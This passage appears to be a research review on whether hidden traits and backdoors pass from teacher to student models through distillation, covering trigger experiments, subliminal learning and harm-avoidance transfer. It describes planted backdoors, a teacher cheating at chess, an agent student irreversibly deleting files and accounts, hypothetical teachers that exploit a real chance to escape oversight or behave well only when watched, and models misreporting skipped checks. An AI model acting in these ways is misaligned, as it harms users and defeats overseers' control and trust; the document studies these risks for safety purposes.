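They also tested the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the numbers 86465 and 19152. The results for text were much the same, with refusal rates between 0 and 5.5 per cent, no higher than the range before distillation. Logit distillation on Dolly gave refusal rates between 6.5 and 46 per cent. Some of these students refused slightly more often in general, and the trigger itself added between 3.5 and 43 percentage points.

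After logit distillation on number lists, students refused between 5.5 and 35 per cent of the time with these three triggers. The highest rate was for 86465 in the larger Gemma student, which had refused only 2 per cent of the time with the three common words. The lists contained no number longer than three digits, so 86465 never appeared whole, but its digits did. Parts of a trigger may therefore be enough to transfer some of the habit. That can't be the full explanation, since the same student also refused 10.5 per cent of the time with "BadMagic", which contains no digits.

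In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of building a trigger from common words. They began with six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models comply with harmful requests. After logit distillation on ordinary instructions, every student complied with fewer than 6 per cent of the triggered requests, although one teacher had complied with 93 per cent. The triggers appeared in at most about 1 per cent of the instructions.

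Triggers made of several common words transferred much better. In one comparison, teachers had learned to answer in French when a prompt contained such a trigger, and their students did so on 50 to 69 per cent of triggered prompts. To find out why, De Muri and colleagues removed every instruction that contained any of the words, then gradually put those instructions back. Transfer increased as they did so, and most of it seemed to come from instructions with only one of the words. All three words did appear together in 128 of about 52,000 instructions.

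These results conflict with those of Mansurov and colleagues on rare triggers, which reached 46 per cent in one student. One possible reason is that five of De Muri and colleagues' six original teachers had weak backdoors, which worked only 10 to 37 per cent of the time. The planted behaviour also differed. Helping with a harmful request goes against a student's safety training, whereas every student already knows how to refuse.

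Adding even a few prompts with the complete trigger makes students much more likely to learn the habit. In Fu and colleagues' experiments with on-policy distillation, students showed the planted behaviour on 32 to 72 per cent of triggered inputs when only 0.5 per cent of prompts had contained the trigger. Sequence distillation also passed the habit on, at a rate of 57 per cent, when 2 per cent of prompts contained the trigger. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, reached 67 per cent with ten triggered examples, repeated over 16 passes through the data.

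This is encouraging for developers, because a handful of faithful prompts for a critical situation might be enough to pass on good conduct. But these researchers tested their students with the same trigger used in training. A staged opportunity to escape may lack the feature that would affect the teacher's behaviour in a real one.

### A French habit hidden in number lists

The text students in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment had only 3,000 examples, and a much larger collection of text can carry a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French. This is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes to a student through data unrelated to the trait.

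After logit distillation on 90,000 lists, the students answered in French to an average of 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names, and to none with male names or no name. With text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists. That student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17 per cent before falling to 8.5 per cent by the end of training.

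So the text in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment may have carried traces too faint to change the students' behaviour. Training on the teacher's Dolly answers did make the teacher's refusal sentence more likely in the larger Gemma student. On triggered prompts, the typical probability of each token in the sentence rose from about 4 to 25 per cent, but at that level a sentence of about twenty tokens would still almost never appear in full. The increase could also be a general effect of training on those answers.

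Subliminal learning depends heavily on how the student is trained. Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The French habit passed on well when they added these weights only to the model's attention layers, but its rate never exceeded 1 per cent when they added them to all the main layers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when all of a student's weights are trained. Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights, which may be why their text students inherited no refusals. However, Qwen's score on ARC-Challenge improved after the same kind of training on number lists, so training all the weights doesn't seem to block every hidden trait.

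### What shared ancestry adds

Subliminal learning also seems to require a teacher and student that started from the same model, and a simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start with weights $\theta_0$ and that the teacher's special training has changed its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the distillation prompts respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

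$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. But if a habit is so well hidden that $J\Delta$ is close to zero, the student hardly moves. A step in the teacher's general direction doesn't guarantee that the student will respond to the trigger as the teacher does. The calculation doesn't apply if the two models started with different weights.

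Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a teacher that had learned to count letters in words. A student that started from the same Qwen model improved from 27 to as much as 60 per cent accuracy by training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron model, from a different developer, stayed at about 9 per cent, although it reached 81 per cent when trained on the task directly.

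Hidden traits can still transfer between models of different ancestry when the distillation data contains parts of the trigger. In one of De Muri and colleagues' experiments, a Mistral student with a Llama 2 teacher answered in French on 69 per cent of triggered prompts. A developer whose new model has a different design and different starting weights should not expect hidden traits, good or bad, to pass through unrelated data. What the new model learns will depend more on the visible content of the prompts and answers.

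### Bad habits lost, and good ones

If a teacher would secretly exploit a real opportunity to escape, a student trained on its ordinary text may not inherit that tendency. The student may also not inherit a teacher's habit of stopping work when it detects a rare sign of danger. Logit distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's output probabilities, is more likely to preserve both. A developer can't use text to remove the bad habit and probabilities to keep the good one without knowing which habits the teacher has, and developers don't know this for situations that nobody can stage.

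Students can also lose good conduct they already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used harmless Dolly instructions to distil larger safety-trained models into smaller ones that already refused most harmful requests. After distillation, compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench rose from 12 to 40 per cent for the Llama student, from 12 to 20 per cent for Gemma and from 18 to 31 per cent for Qwen.

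Half of the training loss came from Dolly's own reference answers, so the teachers were not solely responsible. Formatting also mattered. When Budathoki and colleagues left out the special markers that normally separate chat turns, Qwen's rate hardly changed, though Llama's still rose to 30 per cent. A developer could also add harmful requests to the distillation prompts, but couldn't do the same with a real chance to escape.

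A planted trigger is a poor stand-in for some kinds of good conduct. The word "BadMagic" gives a model no reason to refuse, so a student can't infer the connection from anything else it has learned. But a teacher that reports failures in the logging system because it is generally honest will also admit to mistakes in its code and tell users when a search has found nothing. Ordinary prompts include plenty of these cases, and a student that learns from them may report logging failures too. *Imprinting* (2026) found that a readiness to accept harm carried over in distillation, so broad tendencies can transfer. The trigger experiments therefore probably underestimate how much a student would inherit from a teacher with good general values.

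They may be a better guide to a teacher that behaves well until it is certain that a situation is real. That certainty would act as the trigger, and the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts might look the same as an honest model's. But its misconduct would follow from its goals, which could affect its other answers in ways that a word trigger does not. A student that picked up those goals could then reason its way to the misconduct without having copied an example of it.

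## Harm avoidance carried over by science questions

An attitude to harm, unlike a planted trigger, could affect how a model weighs reasons on many subjects, so a student might pick it up from answers about something unrelated to harm. A developer might then not need a prompt for every critical situation. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which students trained on answers to science questions later made different choices in dilemmas about human safety, depending on which teacher had written the answers.

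### Two versions of one teacher

In *Imprinting*, Yu-Chien Tang and An-Zi Yen used a form of latent adversarial training to train the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in two opposite directions on 22 unfinished sentences. One of them begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed.

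Tang and Yen tested the models on ManagerBench, a set of written dilemmas in which a model must either advance its employer's goal or avoid a stated risk to people. In one dilemma, an AI that runs a delivery fleet can adopt routes that halve delivery times but carry a 5 per cent chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoiding teacher chose the safer option in 56 per cent of dilemmas, the original model in 51 per cent and the harm-accepting teacher in 25 per cent. The versions did not differ significantly in knowledge, in following instructions or in complying with openly harmful requests.

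All three then answered questions in science and other technical subjects. Tang and Yen kept about 6,900 questions that every version had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer per question from each teacher. These answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Each student trained on one teacher's answers and then faced the dilemmas. The table shows how often each student chose the safer option.

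| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 35% | 31% | 46% | 59% |
| Granite 4.1, 8B | 24% | 28% | 45% | 52% |
| Ministral, 8B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 34% |

Qwen2.5 is an earlier model in the teacher's line, while Granite and Ministral come from other developers. Each figure comes from one training run, but over three runs the gap between the two altered teachers' students averaged 23 points for Qwen2.5 and 20 for Granite. The teachers were 31 points apart, so these students reproduced roughly two-thirds of the difference without training on any dilemmas. They were trained by sequence distillation, which had barely transferred the planted refusal habit.

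The original teacher also changed its students substantially, although nobody had altered its attitude to harm. It nearly doubled Granite's rate of harm avoidance, and even the harm-accepting teacher left Granite slightly more careful than before. Some of the improvement reflected general caution. ManagerBench includes dilemmas in which only property is at risk and the practical choice is the better one. Granite made that choice 95 per cent of the time before distillation and 82 per cent after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher.

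### Where the effect was weaker

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with two versions of a Mistral teacher, whose scores on the dilemmas differed by 27 points. The gap between their students was 14 points for Qwen2.5, 6 for Ministral and less than 1 for Granite. Ministral and the teacher come from the same developer, so sharing a developer did not guarantee strong transfer.

Students' refusal of openly harmful requests did not vary consistently with the teacher. Qwen2.5 complied with 12.5 per cent of HarmBench requests before distillation and 20.5 to 22 per cent afterwards, whichever Qwen3 teacher it had learned from. A student can therefore become more careful about injuring pedestrians while complying with more harmful requests.

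The gap was also smaller under on-policy distillation. Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 36 per cent of dilemmas with the harm-avoiding teacher and 28 per cent with the harm-accepting one, while Granite did so in 43 and 33 per cent. Most of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the harm-avoiding teacher's students avoided harm about as often as the original teacher's, which is discouraging for a developer who wants to pass on good conduct. However, these runs used a quarter as many weight updates and a tenth of the peak learning rate, so the change of method may not fully explain the smaller gap.

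### One position in fifty

To find out what in a science answer could carry an attitude to harm, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens. They gave both altered teachers the same opening of an answer and recorded the token that each considered most likely to come next. If teacher $A$ wrote the answer and $B$ is the other teacher, the token $y_t$ at position $t$ is a divergence token when

$$\arg\max_c\, p_A(c \mid y_{<t}) \;=\; y_t \;\neq\; \arg\max_c\, p_B(c \mid y_{<t})$$

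where $y_{<t}$ is the text before that position. In other words, the author's first choice is the token that actually follows, and the other teacher would have picked something else.

About 2 per cent of positions met this definition, and most were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35 per cent of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none in the other teacher's. The word "hold" showed the reverse pattern, with 39 per cent in the other teacher's answers and none in the harm-accepting teacher's.

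Tang and Yen then trained new students on the same answers but left the divergence tokens out of the loss. The gap between the two teachers' students fell from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen positions did not shrink the gap much, and neither omission significantly affected the students' science scores. A small part of the text therefore accounted for a large part of the effect, though not all of it. A position counts as divergent only if the teachers' first choices differ, so many smaller differences in wording could account for the rest.

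Paraphrasing did not remove the effect either. Three other models reworded the answers, and in all nine pairings of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided more harm. But the rewording was not very thorough, at least in the case Tang and Yen examined closely, where it kept over 90 per cent of the words at divergence positions.

Several of the most distinctive words also appear in the sentence endings the teachers learned. The harm-accepting endings include "spread", "how" and "round", and the harm-avoiding ones include "hold", "outcome" and "alone". Some of what passed to the students may therefore be vocabulary from that training. A model that had become careful through ordinary training might not carry such vocabulary into its science answers, and its students might inherit less.

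### Owls in lists of numbers

A preference can also pass through text that contains no ordinary words. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and named the effect subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. A student model trained on the lists, but never given the instruction, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

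The calculation for a teacher and student with the same starting weights is one possible account, and it would explain why the effect is strongest between copies of one model. Dubiński and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues could not pass the love of owls from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

One more specific explanation is that raising the probability of "owl" in a network also raises the probability of certain numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction and that the student learns the same shift. In its experiments, the student learned this direction every time, even when its stated preferences did not change.

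It is unclear how complex a trait can pass this way. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher given an instruction like the one about owls passed on its preference in only one of four models, and the method failed for the claim "AI is superior to humans". Dubiński and colleagues had more success with a teacher whose activations they had altered so that it cheated at computer chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. After training on the teacher's probabilities for lists of numbers, students with the same base model tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent before training.

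Transfer between model families seems to need text with more meaning in it. In phantom transfer, a teacher with a bias answers ordinary instructions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the bias. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that such data has carried biases between the Gemma and GPT families, and that simple numerical summaries of the text's meaning are enough to identify the bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work that attributes the transfer to faint clues that people and language models can often spot by reading the data.

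The harm-avoidance result looks more like phantom transfer than like the owl result. The students started from different weights than the teacher, and the answers were ordinary prose, which could reflect how the teacher weighs things.

### Errors pass on more than correct answers

A student does not copy everything about its teacher equally. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models, which classified images and sounds or predicted text on a very small scale. They compared each student with control models that had the same starting weights but learned nothing from the teacher. They then measured how much distillation had raised agreement with the teacher, separately for the cases the teacher got right and the cases it got wrong:

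$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{right}}(\text{control})$$
$$\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{student}) - A_{\text{wrong}}(\text{control})$$

$A$ is the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer as the teacher. Students often became only slightly more like their teachers. Where the increase was substantial, $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ tended to be larger than $\Delta_{\text{right}}$, and the gap widened as training relied more on the teacher.

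This may be partly because agreement on mistakes has more room to increase. Suppose that a control model already agrees with 95 per cent of the teacher's correct answers and 40 per cent of its mistakes. Distillation can then add at most 5 points to the first figure, but up to 60 to the second. So the result means that a student gets from its teacher mainly what it would not have learned anyway, not that mistakes are easier to learn. That includes the teacher's peculiar mistakes, and also any unusually good habit, although the study did not test for one.

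Tang and Yen kept only the teacher's correct answers, but its acceptance of harm still passed to the student. The obvious precaution of removing wrong answers was therefore not enough to prevent the transfer.

### The dilemmas are also tests

The harm-avoidance study did not test how models act when something is at stake. Each dilemma is a written question with two options, and nobody gets hurt whichever one the model picks. Tang and Yen also used written sentences to create the teachers' attitudes. The students may therefore have learned only a way of answering questions about harm, and a model that chooses the slower routes on paper might not choose them if it ran the fleet. Current models also recognise many tests, which makes a good answer on paper even weaker evidence of how they would act.

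The scores are sensitive to how the question is put. Before any distillation, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 17 per cent of dilemmas when it answered at once and in 35 per cent when it reasoned first. For Granite, reasoning lowered the rate from 33 to 24 per cent. In a pilot study, Tang and Yen trained a teacher to agree or disagree with statements unrelated to safety or personality, and its rate of accepting harm rose from 47 to 65 per cent. The training format alone caused the rise, so they changed their method.

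A partial reply is that the objection concerns the dilemmas used to measure the students, whereas the students were trained on real science questions, which nobody had to stage. A teacher has no obvious reason to hide its attitude to harm while it solves a chemistry problem. If the same attitude shapes both its science answers and its conduct under real stakes, a student could inherit that conduct even though nobody had ever observed it. But the study provides no evidence that the same attitude shapes both. If a teacher is careful in staged dilemmas and reckless when the stakes are real, nobody knows which attitude its science answers would pass on.

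Tang and Yen also tested their students as agents. In these simulations, the proper tool keeps failing, and the agent can switch to one that its instructions describe as harmful. When the forbidden tool's name made the harm obvious, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student used it in 75 per cent of the scenarios where the student used any tool, compared with 68 per cent for the harm-avoiding teacher's student. This gap is small and mostly disappears if unfinished scenarios count as failures.

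An experiment with more realistic actions found a larger effect, but its teacher and student were copies of the same model. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a Llama teacher a habit of deleting files and accounts. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless tasks, and the researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion. They put the student trained on the remaining plans in a simulated system where its commands took effect. It irreversibly destroyed something in 34 per cent of its sessions, compared with 6 per cent for the original model and 11 per cent for the student of a control teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions.

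The result was much less certain when a Qwen student learned from the Llama teacher. In a simpler test of which action a model would take first, the student chose a destructive one 25.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 16.2 per cent for the original Qwen model. The three training runs gave 35, 4 and 37 per cent, so one student became less destructive than the original.

### A better experiment

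A stronger study would measure how both teachers and students behave in real work. It could start with two teachers known to differ in how often they show a habit in ordinary use, such as claiming to have run a check they skipped. Both would answer the same science questions, and students with different starting weights would learn from the answers over several training runs. A control teacher, trained in the same format but without the change in habit, would help separate the effects of the habit from those of the format.

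The researchers would then randomly assign the students real jobs with small, reversible consequences, such as deleting old files that have a backup. If one student misbehaved in 1 per cent of jobs and the other in 2 per cent, each would need about 2,300 jobs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Repeating the comparison with somewhat higher stakes would show whether the gap persisted.

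A useful addition would be a teacher that was careful in written dilemmas but careless in real jobs. Its students' behavior in real jobs would be direct evidence of whether science answers pass on the attitude the teacher shows in dilemmas or the one it shows in jobs. The experiment could only use jobs that are safe to hand over, so conclusions about dangerous situations would still be extrapolations, though better supported.

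### Hard to aim and hard to verify

A developer who wanted to use this kind of transfer would have to control it, and whether a trait transfers at all can depend on small technical choices. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they trained all of a student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when they used the smallest version of LoRA. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, which contradicts the earlier claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. A developer might choose between these settings to save money, without considering how the choice affects which traits transfer.

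Trying to correct a student afterwards can also make it less safe. Tang and Yen trained some of their students further on 5,000 responses from a public safety collection. In the Qwen2.5 student of the original teacher, harm avoidance fell from 46 to 3 per cent, and compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 21 to 60 per cent. Training the student to prefer the safer of two responses worked better, raising its harm avoidance to 52 per cent. The same training raised harm avoidance in the harm-accepting teacher's student only from 31 to 39 per cent, so the choice of teacher still mattered.

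Reading the training data is not a reliable check. Dang and colleagues had a language model search 1,200 already filtered plans for any hint of destruction. The model removed one plan, and students trained on the rest were no less destructive on average. The original filter may even have helped pass on the habit. It had discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the destructive teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks could have carried information to the student even if every remaining plan was harmless.

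Testing the student is more direct, but the result can depend on the question. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite when asked for a story. Researchers who relied on the first question would have missed the transfer. They can reword questions about animals and written dilemmas. But to check what a student has inherited about a real chance to escape oversight, a developer would need to stage the same situation that it could not stage in the prompts.
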